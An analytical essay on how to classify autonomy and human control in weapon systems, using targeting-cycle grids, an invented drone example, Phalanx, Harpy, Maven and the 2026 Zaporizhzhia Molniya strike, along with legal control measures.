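Sheridan himself helped to replace the single scale. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) ask which functions of a system to automate, and to what extent. They assign a separate level of automation to each of four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. The aircraft over the valley would score high on acquiring information, because its sensors sweep the ground without help, and high on analysis if software classifies the vehicles. It would score low on choosing an action, and high on carrying out the attack if the missile guides itself.

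Proud, Hart and Mrozinski, working for NASA in 2003, turned this idea into a table. They took the four stages of the American pilot John Boyd's decision cycle (observe, orient, decide and act) and wrote eight levels for each, which allows 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations. Several of their levels depend on what the computer shows the person. At level 5 of "observe", for example, the computer gathers all the information but displays only what passes a filter. At level 6 of "decide", it shows a shortened list of options with the reasons for their ranking, and at level 7 it leaves out the reasons. A person may approve an option from the list at either level, but at level 7 she has less information for judging it.

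Williams and Scharre add that people use "autonomy" for three independent things: the relationship between person and machine, the sophistication of the machine, and the task it performs. A landmine and a toaster both run without supervision and work with a simple switch. They differ only in their task, but nobody would regulate them alike. Williams and Scharre therefore prefer to speak of systems with autonomous functions, and doubt that it makes sense to call a whole machine autonomous.

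They also warn that "system" can mean almost anything from a microchip to a country's air defences. A Predator drone is unmanned, but the system it belongs to includes a large ground crew. Where the reviewer draws the system's boundary can change how autonomous it appears. If she looks only at the drone, the command to fire comes from outside, and she might assume that a person sent it. She may find that a program sent it if she includes the ground station.

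### Five steps and four options

Persi Paoli, Spazian and Anand (2021) apply the same approach to attacks in *Table-Top Exercises on the Human Element and Autonomous Weapons Systems*. They built a grid for a series of UNIDIR exercises in which experts chose one of four forms of control for each step of the targeting cycle. Under full direct control, the operator performs the step and the system has no autonomy. The other three options place the human in, on or out of the loop for that step, rather than for the whole weapon.

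The UNIDIR team defines some steps more closely than the simple outline of the cycle does. "Fix and track" includes watching the target's surroundings, "target" covers the final checks on risk, rules of engagement and law, and "engage" includes suspending or cancelling the attack. For a drone that hunts rocket launchers, the twenty boxes might look like this:

| Step | Full direct control | In the loop | On the loop | Off the loop |
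|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Operator flies the drone and searches the video | Drone plots a search route and operator approves each leg | Drone searches and operator can redirect it | Drone searches alone |
| Fix and track | Operator identifies the vehicle and keeps the camera on it | Software suggests an identification and operator confirms it | Software identifies and follows, and operator can correct it | Software identifies and follows alone |
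| Target | Operator makes the final checks and picks the target | Software proposes a target, and operator checks and approves | Software settles on a target unless operator objects | Software settles on a target alone |
| Engage | Operator releases and steers the missile | Drone prepares the shot and operator confirms release | Drone fires and guides the missile, and operator can abort | Drone fires and nobody can intervene |
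| Assess | Operator studies the damage and decides what comes next | Software rates the damage and operator confirms the rating | Software rates the damage and starts any second attack unless operator stops it | Software rates the damage and starts any second attack alone |

A profile consists of one box from each row. With four options for each of five steps, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 possible profiles. Engineers would never build most of them, but even if nine in ten were useless, about a hundred would remain, and the American directive has three categories for them. If "semi-autonomous" requires a person to choose or approve the target and leaves the other four steps open, as many as 2 × 4⁴ = 512 profiles could carry the label. They range from a drone that an operator flies by hand to one whose operator only presses a button to approve the target.

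### One drone on two missions

Consider an invented drone with this profile:

| Step | Control | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Off the loop | The drone searches a box on the map by itself |
| Fix and track | On the loop | Software labels and follows vehicles, and the operator can correct it |
| Target | In the loop | The drone proposes one vehicle at a time, and the operator approves or rejects it |
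| Engage | On the loop | The drone fires and guides the missile, and the operator can steer it away |
| Assess | Full direct control | The operator studies the video of the strike |

In American terms, the drone is semi-autonomous, since it attacks only vehicles that an operator has selected.

On its first mission, the drone looks for two launchers that a reconnaissance aircraft photographed a few minutes earlier. It searches a box two kilometres by two for ten minutes. By the second mission, the launchers have driven off, so headquarters enlarges the box to twenty kilometres by twenty and lets the drone search for five hours. The software, the missile and the operator's screen are the same on both missions.

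Suppose the countryside has five ordinary trucks per square kilometre. The software recognises every launcher but mistakes one ordinary truck in a hundred for a launcher.

| | First mission | Second mission |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 4 km² | 400 km² |
| Search time | 10 minutes | 5 hours |
| Ordinary trucks in the box | 20 | 2,000 |
| Expected false proposals | 0.2 | 20 |
| Launchers proposed | 2 | 2 |
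| Share of proposals that are correct | 2 ÷ 2.2 = 91% | 2 ÷ 22 = 9% |
| Grid profile | Off, on, in, on, direct | Off, on, in, on, direct |

On the first mission, an operator who approved everything would kill a truck driver about once in five flights. On the second, she would attack twenty ordinary trucks in one flight if the drone carried enough missiles. Twenty is probably an underestimate, because more trucks will drive into the box over five hours. So her approval was a second check during the first mission, but during the second it is the only protection the people in those trucks have from the software's mistakes.

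She also has less information to judge with. She could study photographs of four square kilometres before take-off, but not of four hundred. A village that was empty at nine o'clock, according to her briefing, may have people in it by early afternoon, but the drone's profile will be the same.

The second mission demands far more of the operator and gives her less information, even though she still sees and approves every target and might, if she is careful, reject all twenty trucks. A reviewer who has only the profile couldn't tell the two missions apart.

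### What the boxes leave out

Persi Paoli and colleagues knew that the grid was incomplete on its own, so their method pairs it with scenarios. In these, they varied whether the target was fixed or mobile, whether anyone was inside it, whether its location was known, and how great the risk to civilians was. They also asked experts to consider the terrain, the time of the attack and how predictable the system was.

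Target type matters because some objects are easier to mistake than others. A radar that transmits on a military frequency is fairly easy to identify correctly, but a pickup truck with a gun on the back looks like many other pickup trucks. The presence of civilians matters even when the identification is correct, because a real launcher in a farmyard may not be a lawful target while civilians are nearby.

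The boxes in the grid depend on communications, because the in-the-loop and on-the-loop options both require a working link. According to the UNIDIR team, a military drone that loses contact typically starts a countdown. If the countdown runs out, the drone flies to a set area and waits there, then perhaps returns to base. A more sophisticated drone might choose its own place to crash, away from people and buildings. Nobody can supervise either drone while the link is down. If the link to the launcher-hunting drone failed a second after the operator approved a target, "engage" would change from on the loop to off the loop with the missile already in the air. A designer should therefore fill in the grid twice, with and without a link.

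The map also omits how many attacks follow from one human decision. The operator of the invented drone approves each vehicle separately. If the drone's makers let the operator approve four vehicles at once, one decision would lead to four strikes, perhaps an hour apart, and "target" would still be classed as in the loop.

The grid covers only the mission itself. Its five steps are the part above the water in a larger UNIDIR model, drawn as an iceberg. Below the water are earlier decisions, such as writing the rules of engagement, vetting targets and estimating collateral damage. After a pilot exercise, the team concentrated on the visible part to leave more time for discussion. That was sensible for a workshop, but the grid leaves out headquarters' decision to enlarge the drone's box, which came before the first step, so a reviewer has to consider it separately.

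### How one step affects the next

The count of 1,024 treats the steps as independent, which is true arithmetically but not in practice. Persi Paoli and colleagues report that the degree of autonomy people consider appropriate for one step may depend on the steps before and after it.

If the operator had searched the valley herself, she would have watched it for ten minutes before the launcher appeared. She might have noticed that it was market day, that a bus kept stopping at the crossroads, or that local farmers drive trucks with long pipes on the back. With "find" off the loop, she first sees the valley when the drone sends her a close-up of a vehicle labelled "launcher". She can judge fairly well whether the label is right, but much less well who is likely to come down the road in the next minute, or whether there is a second launcher in an empty field that would make a better target.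 Automating the search therefore weakens her judgement of proportionality and precautions more than her judgement of distinction, which depends mostly on the object in the picture rather than on everything around it.

Her errors also become lopsided, because she can reject a truck that the software wrongly proposed but can't notice a vehicle that it never showed her. Parasuraman and colleagues argue that automation changes what people do rather than just replacing them. Here it has changed the operator's job from searching a landscape to checking a picture, although her box in the "target" row is the same as it would be without the software.

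Human control also matters in the steps after approval. Because the operator can steer the missile away during its flight, she can approve a target and still change her mind if a child appears. If "engage" were off the loop, her approval would have to account for everything that might happen before impact. Because she also assesses each strike herself, she will find out if the first "launcher" was a crane and be warier of the next proposal. If the software assessed its own strikes, it might well record the burning crane as a destroyed launcher.

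Designers can repair some of this damage without moving any box on the grid. For example, they could show the operator a minute of wide-angle video before she approves a target. "Find" would remain off the loop, but the video would probably improve her judgement more than many changes that would alter the grid.

### Whether to keep levels at all

Some researchers reject levels of autonomy entirely. The human-factors specialist David Kaber reserves "autonomy" for systems that can sustain themselves in their environment, work without help and set their own goals. In his view, a system that lacks any of the three is merely automated, so autonomy has no degrees and "semi-autonomous" is a misnomer. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, takes this definition seriously but finds that it excludes every current weapon, including naval guns that shoot down missiles by themselves. Commanders would refuse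 to use a weapon that did qualify because they couldn't predict what it would do.

Schraagen's alternative borrows from the economist Herbert Simon, who argued that people are rational only within a simplified picture of the world. Schraagen argues that machines are likewise autonomous only within bounds that people have set. He separates *platform autonomy*, the weapon's capacity to select and attack targets once it is running, from *mission autonomy*, which covers what the weapon should do and under which constraints. Despite its name, mission autonomy belongs to people, and hundreds of them may contribute to it through design, testing and target planning. Schraagen concludes that weapons do not fall into sharply separate classes. A munition that circles over an area looking for radars differs from a guided missile only in that people have set looser bounds for it, and he would rather discuss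 how people set those bounds than how to classify the weapons.

Bounded autonomy describes the invented drone well, since its two missions differ only in their bounds. It is less helpful to someone deciding which bounds are too loose, because if every weapon has bounded autonomy, the term doesn't separate the acceptable ones from the rest. Schraagen relies heavily on testing. He says that if a weapon behaves in ways its users did not intend, something was wrong with the constraints, and testing should have revealed it. But the drone could pass every test of its software and still propose twenty trucks as targets on the second mission, because those errors fit the one-per-cent error rate that the testers had measured.

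Others want to replace the overall label with a description of each function. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, Annett and Giordano (2025) say that anyone who calls a system autonomous should state which of its functions are autonomous, within what limits, and how those limits work in practice. For the drone, the limits would have to include the size of the box and the length of the search, so the description would capture the difference that the grid does not show. Although Annett and Giordano criticize levels of autonomy, they later call for "differentiated levels" for different phases of a mission, with more latitude for sorting intelligence than for attacking, which suggests that guidance is hard to write without them.

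Jamieson and Skraaning, in a reply to Kaber, agree that models of types and levels may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they want research to move from artificial tasks to realistic ones. Their criticism applies to the four functions as much as to the ten levels. A profile is therefore at best a hypothesis about what the operator will do, which someone has to test with real people.

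The best defense of levels of autonomy is that a rule needs categories. A commander can't obey an instruction to consider 1,024 profiles, and a court can't enforce one. Williams and Scharre concede that simple scales are ambiguous and of little use to engineers, but say the scales give policymakers a reasonable grasp of the subject and fit easily into legal guidance.

Amoroso and Tamburrini propose "if-then" rules. The "if" part covers what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works, and the "then" part names one of Sharkey's five levels of human control. By default, a person chooses the target, which allows levels 1 and 2, and each exception names the level it allows instead. Level 3, where a person approves a target that the program has selected, might be enough if planners already know the target and its location, or if the weapon operates somewhere like the high seas with no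 civilians around. Level 4 might be acceptable for defending an occupied base or vehicle against incoming missiles. Level 5 would never be acceptable. Swarming, learned decision-making and loitering, which means circling over an area until a target turns up, would all increase the human control required.

These rules treat the drone's two missions differently. The drone operates at level 3. On the first mission, it attacks launchers that people have just located, so it could plausibly qualify for the exception. On the second, it spends five hours searching an inhabited area for any targets it can find, which calls for level 1 or 2. Because the "if" part of the rules covers the area and the search time, the scale in the "then" part can stay short.

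A weakness of the proposal is that the drone's makers could reach level 2 by having it save up its twenty-two contacts and present them as a list. The operator would then choose targets instead of approving them, but she would know no more about any of the trucks than before.

The same terms can also cause confusion when people use them for different categories. *Navigating the Minefield* (Bell, 2025), a paper by an American colonel, proposes three categories, with stricter controls for each step up in autonomy. Its "human-supervised" drones need explicit authorisation for every attack, while its "semi-autonomous" drones may attack within limits that operators have set and continue to oversee. The Pentagon's directive nearly reverses these terms, because its supervised weapons are the ones that pick their own targets. If an order based on the directive permitted only semi-autonomous drones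 near a town, an officer who had learned the terms from Bell might send one that picks its own targets.

The car industry has agreed on a scale of six levels, from no automation to full automation. Persi Paoli and colleagues describe it as internationally accepted and widely used, and point out that it distinguishes cars that can drive themselves only in certain conditions from cars that can do so anywhere. A scale can therefore account for context if its designers include it. The comparison with weapons is limited, because road authorities put up signs and signals that help a self-driving car, while an enemy jams a weapon's communications link, feeds it false signals and hides targets under nets.

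A workable rule for weapons probably needs more detail than a label but not a full scale. It could fix the most important box by requiring a person to approve each target, and limit each search to ten square kilometres and half an hour. These figures are invented, and the right ones would differ between a desert and a suburb. Such a rule would permit the drone's first mission and forbid the second, and an inspector could check the area and time from the mission order without reading any code.

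## Where existing weapons fall on the map

Most weapons have more than one position on the five-step grid, because crews switch modes and communications links fail. The table places four kinds of system according to how armed forces commonly use them. These placements are judgements based on public descriptions, and an engineer with the manuals might place some systems differently.

| | Phalanx ship gun, automatic mode | Harpy, a radar-hunting munition | Drone that finishes the flight alone | Maven, decision-support software |
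|---|---|---|---|---|
| What people set | Threat settings, and when the mode is on | Radar types, search area, launch time | The target itself, picked on video | What to search for, and which proposals to approve |
| Find | On the loop | Off the loop | Direct control | On the loop |
| Fix and track | On the loop | Off the loop | Direct control until lock, then software | In the loop |
| Target | On the loop | Off the loop | Direct control | In the loop |
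| Engage | On the loop | Off the loop | On the loop with a link, off without one | Depends on the weapon |
| Assess | On the loop | Nothing on board does this | People, often with a second drone | People, perhaps with software |
| Last moment to stop it | While the gun is firing | Launch | Loss of the link | Depends on the weapon |

### Guns that defend ships

Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that the United States and many allied navies mount on warships as a last defence against missiles. In automatic mode, it performs the whole targeting cycle. The radar searches the sky, and a computer compares each contact's speed and course with its threat settings. If a contact matches, the gun turns and fires, and the radar tracks the rounds to correct the aim. The computer then checks whether the threat has gone. A crew member can stop the gun at any point, so a human is on the loop at every step.

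The supervisor has less control than this suggests. A subsonic anti-ship missile covers about 300 metres a second, so if the gun opens fire at 1,500 metres, the missile is five seconds from the ship. In that time, she can order the gun to hold fire, but she can't identify the contact. She makes her useful decisions earlier, when she checks for friendly ships and aircraft and turns on the automatic mode. Patriot air-defence batteries can fall in the same boxes on the map, but they have a far longer range.

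Two accidents show that the less well-known steps matter too. During an exercise in October 1989, the Phalanx on the USS *El Paso* hit a target drone and then fired again at the wreck as it fell towards the sea. Rounds struck the bridge of the USS *Iwo Jima* and killed an officer. The failure was in "assess", because the computer still rated the falling drone as a threat. In 1996 the crew of the Japanese destroyer *Yūgiri* fired a Phalanx at a practice target that an American aircraft was towing, and the gun shot down the aircraft. Both airmen ejected safely. The *Yūgiri*'s crew had chosen a target and given the order to fire, but the gun was tracking the aircraft instead.

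### Munitions that hunt radars

Harpy sits at the other end of the grid because its users can't stop it after launch. The grid also has no box for Harpy's "assess" step, since nothing performs it. The munition destroys itself when it hits, and it has no camera to send back a picture. The unit that launched it may infer success when the enemy radar goes silent, but a radar crew that fears an attack will also switch its set off.

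Loitering munitions belong in different columns. The Harop, a later weapon from Harpy's manufacturer, carries a camera and a data link, so an operator can pick the target and break off the dive. An inspector who knew only that an army had bought "loitering munitions" would have little idea where on the map they belong.

### Drones that finish the flight alone

Ukrainian and Russian forces both jam the radio links that small drones depend on, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Their engineers responded with what dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site, calls "last mile" guidance. A pilot flies the drone and selects a target on the video. If the signal then fails, software tracks the target and steers the drone into it. According to Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль*, earlier Russian strike drones mostly used AI this way, and an operator still made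 the final decision to strike.

The operator has seen the vehicle that the drone will hit, which Harpy's user never does. The gap in control is also short. If a drone flying at 25 metres a second loses its link 500 metres from the target, nobody can intervene for the last twenty seconds. In that time the vehicle's crew could climb out and surrender, or an ambulance could pull up beside it, but the operator's information is still much more recent than that of a commander who launched a munition two hours ago.

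How the software responds to losing sight of the target matters more than the twenty seconds. Smoke might hide a truck, or a similar truck might cross in front of it. A cautious designer would have the drone crash in a field, but another might let it look for the nearest vehicle of the same type. The second design lets the drone start its own attack instead of only finishing the operator's, and she couldn't tell from her screen because the link is already dead.

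Jamming also gives engineers a reason to hand over more steps to software. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), an explainer on AI guidance, Maksym Savanevsky discusses why electronic warfare may lose its effect on AI-guided drones and what dummy targets can achieve against them. If the pilot can't count on a link for the last 500 metres, the army will want software for that stretch, but an unreliable link over the last twenty kilometres would also prevent her from picking the target on video.

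### Software that proposes targets

Maven began in 2017 as a Pentagon project to pick out objects in drone video. The software that grew out of it combines satellite images and other sensor data, marks possible targets on a map, and helps staff send the targets they approve to units with weapons. In February 2024 an official at US Central Command told Bloomberg that such software had helped narrow down targets for that month's air strikes in Iraq and Syria, and that people had checked its output. Israel's Lavender, which proposed people rather than vehicles as targets, falls in roughly the same boxes on the map.

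Maven applies no force, so the last chance to stop an attack depends on the weapon the staff choose. An unguided artillery shell can't be stopped after it is fired, but a crew may be able to steer a laser-guided bomb into open ground several seconds after release. A reviewer who examines Maven alone leaves "engage" blank, and one who examines the bomb alone sees a crew that received an order from headquarters. Neither reviewer would notice if nobody had examined the target carefully.

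### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone descended towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than twenty kilometres from the front. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The explosion killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old accounting student; Oleksii Svirin, 41; and Roman Karpii, 48.

The first reports treated the strike as one more drone attack. RegioNews' *Россияне ударили по Запорожью* (2026) relayed a count of two dead and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy, and did not mention autonomy. It placed the attack in the evening, while Шподарева (2026), in *До двох зросла кількість загиблих внаслідок удару Росії по АЗС у Запоріжжі*, quoted the regional governor describing a morning attack. According to both reports, the drone struck the grounds of the petrol station, but in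 later accounts it hit a wall nearby. Early reports of air raids often disagree, but the point of impact matters here because it is a clue to what the drone was aiming at.

*The New York Times* published its investigation seven weeks later, on 24 August. It reported that people sent the drone towards the petrol station and that onboard software was to pick the specific object to hit, probably a propane tank. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* quotes Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the city's air defences, as saying that "machines are making decisions to strike".

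The drone was a Molniya, a fixed-wing aircraft. 24 Канал's *Росіяни почали масово застосовувати в Запоріжжі автономні дрони "Молния" з ШІ* describes it as built from plywood, aluminium tube and foam, and able to carry up to five kilograms of explosive for 30 to 60 kilometres. Báo Hà Tĩnh's *Nga triển khai UAV nhựa xốp dùng AI* puts the price of a basic one at about 300 dollars. The computer that investigators found in these drones, an Nvidia Jetson Orin, starts at 249 dollars, so adding it could nearly double the drone's cost, though the drone would still be very cheap.

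On 1 July, Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had already reported that a Molniya without a control antenna had struck a Ukrainian facility. Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei* quotes him as saying that it carried only a camera and a computer, an arrangement he had previously seen only on another Russian drone, the V2U. Two days later, Zakharchenko (2026) reported in *AI-Controlled Russian Drones Spotted in Mass Use in Zaporizhzhia* that Russia had begun deploying the autonomous version in large numbers. Deployment on that scale fits poorly with the word "experimental" in the August coverage, although Russian forces could be testing a new system by launching it in large numbers.

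### What the wreckage can prove

Ukrainian military officials, drone experts and forensic investigators examined the wreckage. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation by an independent Russian news outlet, says that officials showed the reporters two other AI-equipped drones and that the reporters photographed an Nvidia module inside each. Nvidia confirmed that the photographed hardware was its own. The wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's article.

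| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The drones had no antennas, and a group of about six sent no radio signals | Nobody was steering them by radio | They could have been flying to fixed coordinates |
| Terrain images were stored on the computer | The drone could navigate by comparing them with its camera view | Who or what chose the target |
| A camera and an Nvidia computer were on board | The drone could recognise objects in flight | Whether it used that ability to attack |
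| Experts read code that listed types of target | Its makers trained it to recognise and attack certain objects | Whether the software had picked one before the crash |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* makes the point about the antennas. Cruise missiles have flown to fixed coordinates without a pilot for decades, and nobody would say that they choose their targets. The code is much better evidence than the antennas that the drone chooses its targets. The module was not encrypted, so the experts could read which types of object the drone was supposed to attack, and a weapon that only had to reach a point on a map would hardly need such a list. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told the newspaper that the system had learned in virtual reality to follow particular objects.

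The accounts differ a little on where the code came from. Meduza and Tom's Hardware both say Ukrainian experts could read a module from the attack itself, but the modules the reporters photographed came from drones that failed to explode. The case would be much stronger if the module from the attack exists and someone outside Ukraine can examine it. Without it, the argument is that the drone used in the attack was probably like the others.

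Russian engineers therefore probably built a drone to choose which object to attack at a petrol station, but it is less certain that this one had done so when it hit the wall. According to the published account, the three people died because the drone flew into a building. A human pilot with a video link might have cleared the roof, so removing the pilot may well have contributed to the deaths, but the deaths do not show that the software mistook a person for a propane tank. People also decided to send a drone carrying explosives to a petrol station in a city, and that decision would need a legal justification even if a pilot had steered the drone all the way.

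Kateryna Bondar, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, assessed the case for the newspaper. Rzeczpospolita reports her as saying that if the findings hold up, this would be the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. Tom's Hardware omits that condition. Nover's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* reported her earlier, more sceptical view that killer robots had not yet reached the battlefield in Ukraine. Newsbeast's *«Terminator» στο μέτωπο της Ουκρανίας* also relays her caveat that the technology is not fully autonomous at every stage of an operation.

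The grid supports that caveat. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) and reports from several other outlets have "fully autonomous" in their headlines, but people had already helped find the target by choosing the petrol station. They reportedly gave up the selection of an object and any chance to call off the attack.

### Where "semi-autonomous" stops being clear

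The American category depends on whether an operator selected the target. The Javelin anti-tank missile is an easy case because a soldier puts the sight on one tank, locks the seeker and fires. Nobody can call the missile back, but that doesn't affect its category. The jammed drone in Ukraine differs only in that its pilot locks the target after take-off.

The Zaporizhzhia drone is harder to classify because it depends on what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, people selected it and the software only chose an aim point. Some anti-ship missiles also steer for a particular part of a ship, and few people would call them autonomous for that reason alone. If the target was a propane tank, the software selected it and the weapon was autonomous. A lawyer for the army that launched the drone could also call the station a "specific target group" made up of tanks and pumps.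 Russia isn't bound by the American definitions, but any army that uses similar words could make the same argument.

One test is whether the software's choice changes who is likely to get hurt. On a warship at sea, everyone aboard is part of the same military target, so the choice between the bridge and the engine room rarely raises a new legal question. At a petrol station, the tank may be next to a block of flats and the pumps next to a queue of cars. Someone who approved an attack on "the station" without knowing which object the drone would hit hasn't weighed either risk, so the drone counts as an autonomous weapon by this test.

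A commander who launches a Harpy knowing of only one enemy radar in the search area may feel that she has selected that radar. But if a second radar that nobody knew about switches on first, the munition will dive on that one instead.

Approving targets as a group causes problems even when a person has reviewed each one. Suppose an officer reviews a list of twenty parked trucks from a program like Maven and approves them all at 10:00. Drones then attack one truck every six minutes. They reach the last at 11:54, when a family may be loading furniture into it. The drones still count as semi-autonomous because an operator selected each truck and the definition doesn't limit the time between selection and attack. By then, the officer may know no more about the twentieth truck than a Harpy user knows about a radar.

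The approval step can also be a software setting. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) covers a claim, first published in June 2026, that Ukrainian forces tested drones with a "Terminator mode" near Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Once somebody switched the mode on, the drones reportedly killed Russian soldiers without human oversight. Another Small Wars Journal item (2026) describes a planned battery of 64 interceptor drones that, for now, needs a person only at the last step.

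If these descriptions are accurate, the drones could switch from semi-autonomous to autonomous without a hardware change. Phalanx crews have had a similar switch for decades, but they use it to shoot at missiles, usually over water. The classification a government assigns when it buys a weapon is therefore of little use unless the government also controls who can change the weapon's settings and when, including less visible settings such as what a drone does when it has lost both its link and its target.

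### What outsiders can verify

An investigator who has a drone's wreckage can rule out some boxes on the map. If the drone has no receiver and no control cable, nobody approved its final attack in flight, even if the army that launched it claims otherwise. If it does have a receiver, an operator may have watched the whole flight, or the drone may have flown with the approval step switched off. It is therefore much easier to prove that nobody controlled the last part of an attack than that somebody did.

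The type of aircraft is a poor guide to a weapon's place on the grid. Báo Hà Tĩnh describes Molniyas that pilots steer remotely through Starlink terminals, as well as a reconnaissance version with a zoom camera and no warhead. The attack version without an antenna belongs at the opposite end of the grid from the piloted one. The onboard computer doesn't determine a weapon's place either. Tom's Hardware counts four Russian weapon families, including a modified Shahed drone and a cruise missile, in which Ukrainian investigators have reported a Jetson Orin, a module Nvidia also sells to students. The module can run a program that selects targets, one that follows a target a pilot has selected, or one that only matches the ground to a map.

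Investigators therefore need the software, and in Zaporizhzhia they could read the list of targets because it was not encrypted. Russian manufacturers can add encryption to the next batch. Even readable code shows only what a drone could do. To learn what it did on a particular flight, investigators would need the software version and settings it carried that day and a record of what the software detected, and an explosion may destroy all of these.

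The pattern of many attacks could provide some evidence of how the drones find their targets, even without access to their code. Tom's Hardware reports that workers in Zaporizhzhia have propped plastic sheeting at odd angles around propane tanks to confuse image recognition. If drones kept hitting uncovered tanks but began to miss covered ones, that would suggest they were recognising tanks by sight. If the sheeting made no difference, fixed coordinates would look more likely, although better recognition software could produce the same result. The comparison would need dozens of strikes and an accurate count of the misses.

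The people who hold the evidence also have an interest in how others interpret it. Ukrainian officials gain from publicity about a weapon that alarms foreign governments, though their account may still be true. Russia's defence ministry had not commented on the autonomous Molniya when Báo Hà Tĩnh wrote about it in July. Ukraine has also tested similar systems. Mykhailo Fedorov, its former defence minister, has said that a fully autonomous Ukrainian system attacked fuel stores and military equipment in occupied Crimea in recent months. According to Цензор.НЕТ, he also said that it killed no civilians. Outsiders would find it difficult to check whether the system was fully autonomous or whether it killed civilians.

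Decision-support software leaves even less physical evidence. A bomb makes the same crater whether an analyst studied the target for an hour or accepted a computer's proposal after five seconds. Only the records of the headquarters that approved the attack would show the difference, and outsiders rarely see those unless an official leaks them or a court orders their release. Even an unconfirmed claim about the 2024 Ukrainian test took roughly two years to become public.

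## Control measures set before and during an attack

A commander who will never see a weapon's target can still decide what the weapon may attack, where and for how long, who else will be nearby, and whether anyone monitors the attack. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorts these choices into limits on the weapon, limits on its surroundings, and human supervision. They wrote it for the ICRC and SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, after a 2019 workshop where experts tried different mixes of measures on fictional missions and no single mix suited them all.

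### Three kinds of measure

Limits on the weapon cover its target profile, area, running time and effects, such as how many missiles it can fire in one attack. Engineers can add a fail-safe so that the weapon stops, destroys itself or flies to a set place if it malfunctions or strays outside its limits. A limit on targets achieves more when the targets are military by nature, such as warships, than when their status can change. A house may be a lawful target while enemy soldiers use it, but it looks the same to a camera after they have left.

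Controls on a weapon's surroundings are meant to keep civilians away from it. At sea and in the air, armed forces declare exclusion zones and warn ships and aircraft by radio. On land they use barriers, signs and voice warnings, which have a poor record. Armies fenced and marked minefields, but this did little to protect civilians, and in 1997 many governments agreed to ban anti-personnel mines. Minefields stay dangerous for years, though, so the comparison is a little unfair to a commander who has to keep a road empty for only an hour.

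Supervision requires enough information to judge an attack, enough time to act, and a working way to stop the weapon. According to Boulanin and colleagues, the delay on a control link can range from milliseconds to minutes. An abort command that takes a minute to arrive cannot stop a missile that flies for ten seconds.

One kind of measure can partly make up for another. For example, a weapon that runs for a long time needs a narrower target profile and a smaller area. But Boulanin and colleagues think that weapons aimed at people will probably always need supervision, because a soldier can surrender at any moment and a time limit would not protect him. Some experts at the workshop expected better technology to eventually remove the need for most of these measures. Others held that the law requires human judgement however good the technology becomes. Both groups accepted all three kinds of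 measure as a minimum for now.

### One mission from legal review to assessment

In *Command Responsibility* (2021), Miller, an American army lawyer, imagines an autonomous weapon that destroys tanks with guided missiles and is slightly more likely than a person to mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank. He leaves most of the details open, so suppose the weapon is a drone with four missiles, and a commander expects enemy tanks before dawn on a road between two towns.

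Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Military lawyers therefore decide, years before an attack, whether the army may have the drone and under what restrictions. They base this first decision on design documents and test results, and will rarely reject the drone for a mediocre error rate. Miller explains that false alarms make a weapon unlawful in itself only if they are so frequent that no commander could direct it at a military target under any battlefield conditions. The restrictions therefore matter more than the approval. The review fails if the army later uses the drone somewhere the lawyers never considered, or if a software update changes how it recognises tanks.

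Testers measure how often the drone finds tanks and how often it mistakes something else for one, and an official decides whether the results are good enough. A drone that mistakes one civilian vehicle in a hundred for a tank would still get through a test of 300 civilian vehicles without a mistake about one time in twenty, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. The results also hold only for conditions like those in the test. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) describes a sensor that reports 95 per cent confidence in an enemy truck while pointing at cardboard wheels made to fool it. The percentage is high because it measures how well the image fits the software's model of a truck.

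Headquarters then draws on political instructions, legal advice and maps to write rules of engagement, which state when and against whom its units may use force. A soldier can follow an instruction to avoid populated areas, but somebody has to turn it into coordinates for a drone. The American military already keeps no-fire areas in digital systems, and Miller suggests that autonomous weapons could draw on them. The drone would still apply no restriction to a clinic that moved into a roadside warehouse last week if nobody has added it to the system.

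The commander next approves the target, which is any tank on a particular stretch of road. She has reconnaissance reports, the drone's test results and an estimate of the likely civilian harm. Miller thinks a commander must at least be able to limit where and when the weapon operates. The commander picks the stretch farthest from both towns and an hour with little traffic, and sends troops to block the road at each end. If the stretch were closer to the towns, she might also need no-fire areas or a supervisor.

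She also has to consider other weapons. If two would achieve the same advantage, the law requires her to use the one that puts civilians at less risk. Helicopters might be safer, but Miller's commander wants them over the towns, where pilots are needed to tell fighters from residents. This is reasonable, but almost any commander could say the same, since helicopters are almost always needed elsewhere. Her approval can also fail for a more ordinary reason, for instance if a farm track she doesn't know about joins the road between the roadblocks.

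At 04:10 an operator activates the drone for fifty minutes. He has to decide whether the plan still fits the facts, so he needs to know whether the roadblocks are in place and the tanks are still coming. If a fault delays the launch until 06:00, the drone will spend its fifty minutes searching for targets among farmers on their way to work.

Lawyers disagree about when an attack with an autonomous weapon begins. Some say it begins when the weapon detects or selects a target. Boulanin and colleagues say it begins at activation, because from then on the weapon endangers anything in its area that fits the target profile, even if its sensors haven't detected it yet. Their view is more practical because it requires precautions at a time when a person is there to take them. But it doesn't limit how long one attack may last, so it needs a separate time limit.

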